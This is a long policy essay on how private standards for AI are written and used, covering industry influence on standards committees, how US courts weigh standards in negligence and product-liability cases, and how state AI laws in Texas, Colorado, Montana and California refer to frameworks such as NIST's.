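The NFPA publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt with few changes. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls, but not the plastic conduit made by Carlon, a division of Indian Head. Carlon said its product was more flexible and cheaper to install. The steel producers said it might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. Both sides accepted that this concern had some scientific basis.

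One of the NFPA's expert panels first rejected plastic conduit, then reversed its decision in December 1979 after further fact-finding and field demonstrations. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), no single interest could hold more than a third of the seats on such a panel. That limit did not apply at the annual meeting in Boston in May 1980, where a simple majority of the members present could accept or reject the proposal. Anyone who had joined at least 30 days earlier could vote.

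Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied's 155 recruits included the wife of its national sales director, and the steel group paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. Few of the recruits had the documents needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke against the proposal. The members sent the proposal back to the panel by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted with the majority, everyone else favoured plastic by 390 to 164.

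Carlon appealed to the NFPA's board, which decided that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them. A jury later agreed that Allied had violated no rule, and that it had acted partly because it believed plastic was unsafe. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it awarded Carlon $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law would triple. The trial judge overturned the verdict. American antitrust law protects companies that lobby the government, even to hurt a competitor, and the judge thought the same protection covered an attempt to influence a code that so many governments adopted. The appeals court reinstated the verdict.

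The Supreme Court upheld the appeals court by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Justice William Brennan wrote that the NFPA was a private association with no official authority, and that many of its decision-makers had a financial interest in restricting competition. A company with such an interest that helps decide a standard does not have a lobbyist's immunity from antitrust liability. Following the association's rules does not protect the company if those rules fail to prevent bias.

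The holding covers only the harm that a standard causes through its own influence on the market, for instance when inspectors and contractors avoid an unlisted product. Carlon received nothing for sales lost as a result of governments writing the code into law. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that participants who help write codes would now face antitrust suits whenever their efforts reduced competition. Brennan admitted that the case was "close to the line" but replied that companies could still argue their case to a committee and lobby governments directly, as long as they did not pack the body that made the decision.

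The NFPA approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three stories in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987, a year before the ruling. Carlon won compensation through the lawsuit, but the ruling came too late to correct the standard.

In both cases the injured party was a competitor that had lost sales, the kind of injury antitrust law is designed to remedy. The people harmed by a weak AI standard will often not be competitors. If developers agreed on a lax test for bias in hiring software, a rejected job applicant would probably have no antitrust claim, because the applicant does not compete with them. The threat of a suit like Carlon's is therefore likely to protect rival firms better than it protects the public.

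### Commercial stakes and delay

Companies usually influence standards in less dramatic ways than packing a meeting. When they prefer different texts, they can delay a standard by continuing to argue. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) estimates how much time this adds at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the internet runs on.

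The IETF was well suited to such a study because its drafts and mailing lists are public and its mix of participants changed quickly as the internet became commercially important. People from private companies made up about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80 percent by 2001. Timothy Simcoe, an economist at Boston University, collected 3,521 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003 and analysed the 2,601 that had been revised at least once. For each working group he calculated what he called a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net.

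Groups with more company participants might also have had harder technical problems, so simply comparing groups would have been misleading. Simcoe therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental papers as a control. The same groups publish these papers through the same review process, but the IETF does not endorse them as standards, so companies have much less reason to fight over them. If commercial conflict causes delay, a higher share of company participants should slow standards more than it slows these papers.

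Simcoe found in his main estimate that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other papers. Private-sector participation in the groups rose by about 30 points, which implies 234 extra days for a typical standard, when the average standard took 774 days. The effect was strongest for standards close to the applications people use, where technology was changing fastest and companies had products to protect.

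The size of the delay is uncertain. Comparing only documents from the same working group reduced the estimate to 5.4 days per point. Authors might also have given up on a controversial standard and published it as an informational paper, which would make the two kinds of document look too similar. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 12.3 days. Over 30 points, these two estimates imply a delay of between about five months and a year. In the main estimate, standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer still, perhaps because such authors have little to offer companies in a bargain. This result was not statistically significant when Simcoe compared documents within the same working group.

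An email address is also only a rough guide to someone's interests, and Simcoe measured how long standards took but didn't assess their quality, which some of the delay may have improved. The IETF settles questions by "rough consensus", as judged by a group's chair, so the figures may not apply to ISO's national ballots. Still, the result fits Kenneth Withers's recollection that Sedona's drafting slowed once plaintiffs and defendants had formed camps, and it comes from much better data. Delay may do more harm in safety standards than in internet standards. Companies need a common internet standard to make their products work together, but a company that dislikes a safety requirement may be happy with no standard.

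### Who sits on the AI committees

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight, to support the EU's AI Act. The two bodies gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. They publish no list of its participants, and under their code of conduct people at meetings are not to reveal who else was there.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to identify who works on JTC 21. The organisation, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned working on the committee, and added others named in colleagues' posts or conference profiles. It found 143 people, of whom 54 (38 percent) represented corporations, 24 (17 percent) consultancies, 23 (16 percent) universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 percent) civil society. The report does not break down the other 29.

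News coverage, such as *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), gave the combined share of corporations and consultancies, which was 55 percent. Whether business had a majority in the sample therefore depends on whether consultants count as business. Corporate Europe Observatory groups them with corporations because they need not disclose whose interests they represent, and its sources said that large companies pay them to speak in countries where the companies have no office. That may well happen, but a consultant could also be working for a small firm or a public agency.

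The corporate category is also broad, covering companies that mainly sell AI and others that may mainly use it, in fields such as medical devices and telecoms. Under ANSI's approach, these could count as separate interests. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones. The largest groups came from a few multinationals, with four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei. The count is stronger evidence that business representatives outnumber everyone else than that representatives of a few technology giants do.

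The sample is also incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the combined share of corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 percent to nearly 68 percent, depending on who the 57 missing people are. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect bias in who reports their membership online, but consultants have an obvious reason to advertise it. In any case, the Commission conceded the main point when it told the campaigners that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

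Evidence on the national committees is firmer, because some publish their membership lists. These committees also matter more, since national delegations vote on JTC 21's drafts. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry holds more than half the places on the British, French and Dutch AI committees, while civil society holds two of the 89 British places and 4 percent of the French ones.

The European system balances representation by country, but a multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch and so be heard through several delegations. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions before it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". The company still has to persuade the other members of each national committee, which is harder than packing a single meeting with supporters. Microsoft employees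 regularly lead at least three delegations, but the rules require them to present the position agreed by their national committee.

Membership lists can exaggerate or understate influence. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and no more than five wrote the standards. On a committee like this, two diligent campaigners could have more influence than thirty companies that never read the drafts, although large companies are the members most able to pay someone to read them.

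Much less is known about SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, where some of JTC 21's texts originate. In January 2025 a vice president of Huawei's research arm was its chair, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia were among the convenors of its working groups. People active in both committees said large technology companies had almost no counterweight there. No one has published a count of SC 42's members. The latest figures for ISO as a whole come from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants together made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations made up 3 percent.

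A dispute over ISO 42001, a management standard for AI, shows how influence at one level can carry over to another. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor on the same subject. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use 42001 to meet the AI Act's requirement for quality management. Other experts objected that 42001 dealt with how an organisation runs itself, while the Act deals with product safety. The Commission agreed that the two did not match, because "risk" in the ISO standard means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 eventually decided to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The committee resisted a text that suited large companies, but the argument delayed its work by more than a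 year.

### Expertise, seats and the cost of taking part

The European Commission defends the committees mainly by arguing that standards are highly technical and need industry's knowledge. It also said that civil society experts were "clearly more numerous" on JTC 21 than in work on other safety laws. It added in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle for standards organisations and part of the code of conduct that JTC 21's participants must follow. The campaigners then complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in adopting AI standards. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, had meanwhile published a table of the committee's projects, which he called highly unusual for a standards committee.

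The argument from expertise is strong for some subjects and weak for others. Engineers who build AI systems are probably the best people to say how to measure a system's error rate, but they have no special authority on how many more errors a hiring system may make about women than about men. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation in standards work, accepts that leaving technical details to committees has some advantage, but objects to handing decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations. A single clause can involve both technical details and rights. For example, a requirement to test a system on "representative" data needs a statistical method and a decision about which groups must be represented.

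EU law guarantees civil society a place in European standards work through organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests, and the EU helps fund one organisation for each group. These organisations can speak and comment but cannot vote. Because working groups proceed by consensus, persistent participants can still change a text, and several told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said the real test would come with the votes.

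Taking part is expensive even for those who have a seat. Members usually pay a fee to the national body, and experts cover their own travel and hotels. Time is the largest burden. Giorgi described attending the meetings and consolidating her side's comments as a full-time job, and someone from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents. The four funded organisations have no automatic right to join the ISO and IEC committees, and Dornier estimated that joining would double the resources they need. A large company can spread these expenses over worldwide sales and may recover them many times over if the final text matches what it already does.

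Small companies have much the same complaint as trade unions about who can afford a seat on the committees. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) list unequal participation and influence in the committees among the problems AI providers face, along with the annual cost of complying with the standards. Robert Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI association, and Linda Jäck works for a policy institute linked to the investment firm General Catalyst, so both have an interest in lighter rules.

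The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that two of the university's academics, Karen Yeung and a co-author named Shaw, want the Commission to take over the most contentious digital standards from the committees and issue them as "common specifications". This would make a public authority answerable for choices about rights. The Commission would still need technical advice, much of it probably from the same companies, but it could reject that advice without the companies' consent. Paying more of the costs of unions and consumer groups would be a smaller, easier change, but it would not give them a vote.

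## Reasonable care: what courts do with standards

A company can usually ignore a voluntary standard without breaking any law. But if someone gets hurt and sues, lawyers on both sides will look for standards that help their case, and the judge has to decide what the jury may hear about those standards and what it may conclude from them.

An injured person in the United States can bring two main kinds of claim, negligence and product liability. In negligence, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of the standard of care, and so caused the harm. The standard of care is the caution a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. Product liability concerns the product more than its maker's behaviour. A product may be defective because it was not made to its design, its design is unsafe, or its warnings are inadequate. Under the strict rule of section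 402A, the seller is liable for a defect however careful the seller was.

English judges were already applying a test of ordinary prudence in 1837, in a case about a hayrick that caught fire and damaged nearby buildings. Neighbours had repeatedly warned the owner, who believed the hay was safe. The court held him to what a prudent person would have done, not to his own judgment. How other people managed their hay was a good guide to what was prudent, though common practice is a worse guide when everyone is careless.

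### When a whole industry lags

The best-known American case on that problem is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Tugs without working radio receivers missed weather reports that would have warned their crews of a storm, and lost the coal barges they were towing. According to the extract in Whitney's *Economics 319* course notes, only one line supplied its tugs with radios, while the others relied on sets that belonged to the crew and were "partly a toy". Judge Learned Hand wrote that an adequate receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously a great protection to the barges, and he held the owners liable. He reasoned that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that the courts must finally decide what care requires.

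Hand's rule went further than the facts required. One company already supplied radios and many crews carried their own, so he was telling slow owners to adopt a known precaution. Custom still matters under his rule. In a 1982 New York case, a jury could consider the widespread use of shatterproof glass in shower doors when deciding whether the defendant had been careful. Either side can use custom as evidence, but it does not automatically decide the case.

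Courts defer more to doctors. In a malpractice case, the ordinary practice of the profession largely defines the standard of care, and expert witnesses tell the jury what that practice is. Courts mostly give this deference to licensed professions that can discipline their own members. Software engineers generally don't need a licence, so an AI developer would find it hard to argue that its conduct was reasonable just because other developers do the same.

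### The survey of 107 cases

In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) examined what courts have done with standards since. Justin Hurwitz is a legal academic at the University of Pennsylvania, where Yike Lu was a law student. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for reported decisions with phrases such as "industry standard" or "technical standard" near "liability". They also searched for the names of standards bodies, such as IEEE or ANSI, combined with terms from liability and product law. They checked the results by hand and kept 107 cases in which the court seriously discussed how a standard bore on its decision.

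They compared the cases by the theory of liability, why a party offered the standard, the standard's origin and date, whether it applied to the defendant, and how expert witnesses used it. They added a category for cases in which a statute or federal rule gave compliance a legal effect beyond its value as evidence, for instance by creating a presumption in the defendant's favour.

In negligence cases, judges tended to admit standards as evidence without treating them as the rule. In a 2022 case against a Michigan power company, Consumers Energy, the court considered a national electrical safety code and the company's internal standards but held that neither was binding. It gave more weight to a condition in the company's federal permit, because the company was legally obliged to meet it. In product cases, an industry standard may help to show whether a safer design was practical, but it is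 of little use in deciding whether there was a manufacturing defect, where the issue is whether one item matched its own design.

A standard is poor evidence of what people knew before it was published, but it may still show what they could have built then. In 2002 Mississippi's supreme court refused to treat a standard that the IEEE published in 1975 as proof of what the industry knew in 1974. In 2008, however, a federal appeals court let a claimant's expert rely on an ANSI standard newer than the scissor lift in the case to show that a more stable design had been feasible.

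Some courts have considered how a standard was written, which links these cases to the disputes over who sits on committees. In 2022, a federal judge in Georgia treated ISO's drafting process as a reason to trust its standards. In 2003, a Wisconsin appeals court was less impressed by an ANSI standard, noting that it was voluntary and that there was evidence the committee did not represent a broad cross-section of interests. A company that dominates a committee may therefore end up with a standard that helps it less in court, although a single Wisconsin case is weak evidence that this happens regularly.

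Courts sometimes exclude a standard because it is meant for someone other than the party whose conduct is at issue. Federal workplace-safety rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) apply to employers, and several judges have excluded them from suits against manufacturers, though others have admitted them. An Ohio court excluded a hammer standard that the defendant wanted to use against the hammer's user, because jurors might have thought that private advice was binding on users.

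Experts cause much of the remaining trouble. In 2001 a federal judge in New Jersey excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards in his report without applying them. Yet courts often let experts who cite no standard testify, and leave the jury to decide how much the omission matters. Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often courts treated standards as a question of evidence. The parties argued less about whether a standard defined reasonable care than about whether it would inform or mislead the jury.

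Their main finding is that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Compliance can still help a defendant considerably. In 2015 a federal court in Georgia refused to let a claimant seek punitive damages (awarded on top of compensation, to punish the defendant) from the maker of a forklift that met ANSI and OSHA standards.

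The finding fits what Hand wrote in 1932, but the survey cannot show how often each outcome occurs. The sample is small and not random. It leaves out unreported decisions, cases that settled before a judge wrote about the standard, and disputes where a company's compliance persuaded the claimant not to sue. Hurwitz and Lu do not report how many of the 107 cases went each way, and they describe their categories as recurring questions, not as firm conclusions about what courts do.

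They also disclose that they used AI extensively. After people had summarised the cases and outlined the article, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro looked for further patterns and wrote the first draft of the two parts that analyse the cases and apply them to AI. Hurwitz then revised the draft. In one prompt, they told the model that its work contained at least one incorrect citation and asked it to find an example. The published article still contains at least one error. A footnote cites *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, apparently a blend of two unrelated cases that appear separately elsewhere in the text. The main finding does not depend on that footnote, and older cases support it independently, but a lawyer should check the citations before relying on them.

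### Sullivan, Kim and the design-defect split

Courts disagree most sharply about whether a manufacturer may defend a design by showing that it met a standard. In one case, Michael Sullivan was seriously injured at a building site when the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold collapsed under him. Two spring-loaded pins held the platform in place, and he argued that a user could accidentally turn them out of position. He sued the manufacturer, Werner, and the retailer, Lowe's, but dropped his negligence claim at trial, leaving only strict liability.

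The trial judge barred any mention of ANSI or OSHA standards. During deliberations the jurors asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA. When they asked to examine a scaffold, the defence lawyers covered its certification stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), Justice Mundy agreed with the trial judge that Werner could not tell the jury its scaffold's pins met the ANSI standard. Because Pennsylvania still follows section 402A, she wanted the jury to look at the scaffold, not at how its maker behaved or whether a standards organisation would have approved of it. Evidence about the product's own features is presumably still admissible, so Werner could have shown how firmly the pins held the platform.

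Chief Justice Todd (2023), dissenting in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, thought a manufacturer's conduct and its design choices were largely inseparable. In her view, standards could help a jury judge whether a safer design was technically possible and what it would cost. She also called it unfair that Pennsylvania let claimants show that a product fell short of a standard but barred manufacturers from showing that it met one. This is her most persuasive point, since if a standard is irrelevant to a product's safety, neither side should be able to use it as evidence.

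Todd cited a count by the Product Liability Advisory Council, which supported the defendants' position. By that count, 46 states admit evidence of compliance with voluntary industry standards, and 44 admit evidence of compliance with mandatory government standards. Only Montana shared Pennsylvania's approach. Sullivan's lawyers counted just fourteen state supreme courts that allowed such evidence, and only in certain circumstances. Todd is probably right that most states admit it, but the number depends on whether lower-court rulings and conditional approvals count.

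Only two of the other five justices joined Mundy's opinion, so Hurwitz and Lu overstate its authority when they call it the court's holding. The law firm Faegre Drinker's note on the case, *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States*, says more accurately that the split leaves the rule uncertain.

Justice Donohue (2023) cast the deciding vote in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* and wrote in her concurrence that the record contained too little information to settle the question. Werner's lawyers had never given the trial judge the ANSI standard itself. To show what a judge would need to know, she described how a ladder standard from another lawsuit was drafted. A trade group of ladder manufacturers and suppliers had paid for the work, though the usual one-third limit on committee seats applied. The committee had based its requirements on current designs, and manufacturers tested their own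 ladders for compliance. If the scaffold standard also just recorded what manufacturers already did, compliance would prove only that Werner had behaved like its competitors.

Donohue's approach has the clearest implications for bodies that write AI standards. A court that followed it would want to know who wrote a standard, which risks they considered and who checks compliance. If a committee kept no public record of this, companies using its standard would have little to show a judge.

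California's supreme court had taken a different position five years earlier, in *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (Kruger, 2018). The driver had lost control of a Toyota pickup and gone off an embankment. He argued that the truck was defective because stability control, which helps prevent skids, was not standard equipment. The jury heard that no manufacturer then included it as standard on pickups, and found for Toyota.

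The supreme court upheld the verdict. According to Justia's summary, *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2018), a manufacturer may not escape liability by using industry custom to show that it acted reasonably, but it may use the same evidence to help the jury decide whether the product was as safe as it should have been. The court also said, in a passage quoted in Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast* (2018), that a product could be defective even if it had the same safety features as competing products.

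Mundy's opinion and Kim reach different results, but neither would let a company win merely by matching its industry. They differ over whether jurors can use the evidence for one purpose and ignore it for another. As Donohue pointed out, Kim concerned what manufacturers did rather than a written standard, so it is an imperfect precedent for a company that wants to cite ISO or ANSI standards.

### Whether AI frameworks already define reasonable care

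NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is the best-known voluntary framework for AI in the United States. It helps organisations identify and manage the risks of their systems. Fryc writes in *Incentives or Obligations?*, a post for the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, that courts are "already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues similarly write in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through tort law.

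The evidence does not fully support these statements. Fryc's two authorities on the standard of care date from 2000 and 2012, both more than a decade before NIST published the framework. They show that courts admit voluntary guidelines as evidence, which nobody seriously disputes. Fryc is also more cautious in the discussion than in the opening summary, writing that courts "can" use the framework in this way. Kierans and colleagues rely on the tugboat case, *The T. J. Hooper*, and they too soften the claim by referring to the framework's "potential legal weight". The case shows that a judge may require more care than is customary in an industry, but it does not establish that a particular document defines what the judge should require.

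Neither Fryc nor Hurwitz and Lu names a decision in which a court used the NIST framework or ISO 42001 to define the standard of care. *Negligence & AI* (Och, April 2026), an article by a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, doesn't name one either. Och expects courts to assemble the standard from several sources, including industry practice, internal policies and voluntary frameworks. An unreported or more recent decision may exist, but none of these works cites a case to support the claim that courts already use the NIST framework or ISO 42001 in this way.

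The nearest example, *Benavides v. Tesla*, involved a different kind of standard. In this lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla wanted to cite a classification of automated-driving systems by SAE, an engineering society. Tesla said its software was "level 2" under that classification, meaning that a driver must supervise it at all times. The plaintiffs tried to exclude the classification as prejudicial, but the judge let Tesla use it. In August 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. It is unclear from the verdict how much weight the jurors gave the classification.

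Hurwitz and Lu expect AI frameworks to play much the same part. Experts will use them to explain what competent development looks like, and claimants will cite them to show that a precaution was feasible. They doubt that courts will soon treat any framework as the definition of reasonable care, because custom is persuasive mainly when it reflects long experience of accidents. Car safety standards settled after decades of crashes, but committees are writing AI standards before most of the accidents have happened.

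Early settlements may also delay any ruling. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the main claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death after he used a companion chatbot. The parties reportedly settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule on the standard of care.

However, evidence can change behaviour without defining the law. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated X-rays in 1895, and by 1897 an American court had admitted one as evidence, although many doctors considered the technology unproven. Surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, partly for their own protection. A company's lawyers may likewise recommend the NIST framework simply because they expect a jury to hear about it. Fryc and Kierans and colleagues are right about that incentive, but they have not shown that courts treat the framework as the standard of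 care. Some legislatures have separately given the framework legal force by making compliance a statutory defence.

### A purchase that a manager approved

Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to order its supplies. The hotel has adopted a voluntary framework that requires a person to approve any purchase of hazardous goods. The hotel's usual pool chlorine is out of stock, so the agent chooses a cheaper product that reacts dangerously with the chemical still in the feeder. A manager takes two minutes to approve a batch of 40 orders, including this one. An attendant loads the new product, the feeder releases chlorine gas, and a guest suffers lung damage.

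If the guest sues the hotel for negligence, the guest hardly needs the framework to establish a duty, because a hotel must take reasonable care of its guests anyway. The argument will be about whether the hotel was careful enough. To show that it was, the hotel's lawyers will point out that people with relevant experience wrote the framework, that it addressed this risk, and that a person approved the order as the framework required. If few hotels do that much, they will add that theirs was more careful than most.

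The guest's lawyers can use the same document. Forty orders in two minutes is three seconds each, and they will argue that nobody can check a chemical substitution in three seconds. If the framework requires the approver to understand the purchase, the log is evidence that the hotel did not comply. If it requires only a click, the hotel complied, but the guest will argue that the requirement was too weak. Hand's reasoning in *The T. J. Hooper* would support that argument if an expert could show that software to flag incompatible chemicals was cheap and available. The lawyers can also cite the framework as evidence that the hotel knew an agent might order something dangerous.

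Each side would then test the document in the ways Hurwitz and Lu describe. The guest would ask whether hotel chains and software vendors had dominated the drafting. The hotel would object if the guest relied on a later edition with a stricter approval rule. A judge might admit that edition to show that a better check was feasible, but it would be weak proof of what the hotel should have known earlier. An expert for either side would have to apply the framework to the approval log, not just cite it.

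The hotel's own promises could hurt it more than the framework could. If its internal policy says that a manager carefully reviews every order, the guest will cite the policy as evidence of what the hotel considered reasonable. Och warns that a company's statements about best practice can become a "self-imposed duty". According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts have often been reluctant to impose such a duty unless someone relied on the promise or it increased the risk. The policy could still count as evidence of carelessness. But written policies also help the hotel show that it thought about the risk, so it would do better to keep them and promise only the checks its managers have time to make.

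The guest must also prove causation. The hotel will argue that a manager who had studied the order for ten minutes would still have approved it, because only a chemist would have spotted the problem. It will also argue that the attendant should have read the label. The guest's case would be stronger if the product page had carried a clear warning and the agent had left it out of the approval request. Records of what the manager saw could therefore matter more than the fact that the manager approved the order.

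The guest might also sue the agent's developer, claiming that the approval screen was defectively designed. A court would first have to decide whether the agent is a product. The developer would probably reply that the framework made approval the hotel's job. The hotel could answer that the developer's screen made approving 40 orders at once the easiest option. If the developer claimed that the screen met a technical standard, a Pennsylvania judge who followed Mundy would exclude that claim but probably let the jury see how the screen worked. Under Kim, a California judge could admit evidence of common industry practice to help the jury assess the design, though not to excuse the developer.

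If the agent had instead deleted a corporate customer's booking records, the customer would probably sue for breach of contract, because the loss would be purely financial and American courts often bar negligence claims for such losses. If the contract required the hotel to follow the framework, deleting the records without a person's approval could be a breach, whether or not other hotels took the same precaution.

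## Reference: private standards in statutes and regulation

Hurwitz and Lu expect judges to keep treating private standards as evidence unless a statute or regulation expressly tells them to defer to one. Governments often rely on outside texts. By 2011, U.S. federal regulations incorporated standards and other outside documents nearly 9,500 times, according to research for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work.

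Full incorporation gives a private standard the most legal force, because anyone who breaks the standard then breaks the law. The weakest laws only require a company to disclose whether it follows the standard, or to consider the standard when writing its own policy. In between, a law can give a company that follows the standard a defence, or presume that the company has met its legal duties. The choice largely determines who has to prove what in court.

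Private bodies also revise their standards, so a law can refer either to one dated edition (a static reference) or to whichever edition is current (a dynamic reference). Suppose a law requires firms to follow a standard on logs for AI agents, and the committee that wrote the standard later doubles the time that firms must keep them. With a static reference, the old period applies until the legislature amends the law. With a dynamic reference, the longer period becomes law on the day the committee publishes it, without a vote by the legislature.

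### Disclosure and consideration

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act does not name any particular standard, and a developer could probably satisfy this clause by explaining that it had found no suitable one. But the developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. If it promises to follow a standard and then doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

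The attorney general would have to prove that the developer broke its published commitment, and the quality of the standard would hardly matter. A revised standard has no automatic effect, although the developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. According to Fryc, it requires developers to disclose how they "handle" incorporating outside standards.

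A 2025 Montana law imposes a duty to consider recognised frameworks, but only where AI controls critical infrastructure. The deployer must have a reasonable risk management policy that considers the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO's AI management standard or another recognised framework. A water company could read NIST's advice on testing, decide that its own method suited its pumps better, and write down why. To show a breach, the state would have to prove that the company had ignored the frameworks or that its policy was unreasonable. Because the law's reference is dynamic, the company should look again when NIST revises its framework, but may conclude nothing needs to change.

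These duties require companies to read standards but not to follow them. They may matter most in later lawsuits, where a written account of what a company considered and what it rejected would be useful evidence for either side.

### Defences in Texas and Colorado

An affirmative defence leaves the legal duty unchanged but protects a company that can prove it followed the referenced text. In the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, section 552.105 protects a company that discovers its own violation in one of several ways, such as adversarial testing or feedback from other people. An internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI, a supplement to its main framework, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework. A company that follows NIST faithfully but whose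 review misses the violation gets no protection from this clause. Fryc describes the defence more broadly than the statute does, as covering developers and deployers that comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one.

The defence is also less valuable than it sounds. Most of the Texas prohibitions cover only intentional conduct, such as deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a company with that intent is unlikely to be managing its risks carefully. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, so the defence would not help the hotel whose agent bought the wrong pool chemical if the injured guest sued for negligence.

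Because the reference is dynamic, a company that still follows the old edition after NIST revises its profile could lose its protection, and the clause provides no transition period. Substantial compliance may also be hard to prove. NIST wrote its framework as a set of outcomes for organisations to adapt to their own needs, so it has no pass mark, and NIST issues no certificates. Compliance with ISO 42001 is easier to prove because outside auditors certify it.

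Colorado went further than Texas but later pulled back. Its 2024 AI Act covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It required deployers to run a risk management programme that met NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or an equivalent. It also gave companies a defence if they could prove that they had found and corrected the violation and were otherwise complying with such a framework.

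No company ever had to comply with these provisions. CBS News (2026) reported that lawmakers had been working to revise the act since its signing, and its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, conceded that he was "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time. A state working group proposed deleting the references to outside standards. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the 2024 act, which had been due to take effect on 30 June. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirmed that the old act would not take effect.

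The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, entirely replaces the old part of the state code. It drops the mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments (Holland & Knight, 2026). Instead, it requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights when an automated tool materially influences a decision about them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

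Colorado's retreat counts against Fryc's view that writing voluntary frameworks into law "appears to be gaining momentum". Legislators in several states did introduce bills modelled on existing laws, but Colorado's law, the only state law that both required and rewarded the use of recognised frameworks, never applied to anyone.

Fryc surveys bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would matter more than the Texas defence. They would protect companies from product liability suits by injured people. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the attorney general a data sheet on the system's foreseeable risks and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. A deployer would need only a risk management framework that incorporated outside standards. These bills could partly undo Learned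 Hand's rule in *The T. J. Hooper*, because a jury could no longer hold a qualifying developer liable on the ground that its whole industry had lagged. Much would depend on whether judges read "best" practice as stricter than common practice.

Texas and Montana both accept "recognised" frameworks without specifying who must recognise them. A new practitioner text could therefore qualify, but a company that relies on one may not learn whether it does until a court rules. A New York bill would instead let the attorney general designate the standards that qualify. Companies would know in advance which standards they could rely on, and a text would have no legal effect until the attorney general approved it.

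### Presumption and full incorporation

Under a presumption of conformity, a company that shows it followed the standard is treated as having obeyed the law unless the regulator proves otherwise. A bill in Washington State would create such a presumption for companies that follow NIST's framework or ISO 42001, but the technique is mainly European.

When a law incorporates a private standard by reference, companies can no longer choose whether to follow it. If a city adopts the National Electrical Code, for example, an electrician who departs from the code breaks the law. An inspector still has to prove the breach, but not that the rule was reasonable. Incorporation can also affect private lawsuits, because many American courts treat the unexcused violation of a safety law as negligence in itself. Violating the standard, which would otherwise have been one piece of evidence, can then establish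 that the defendant was careless.

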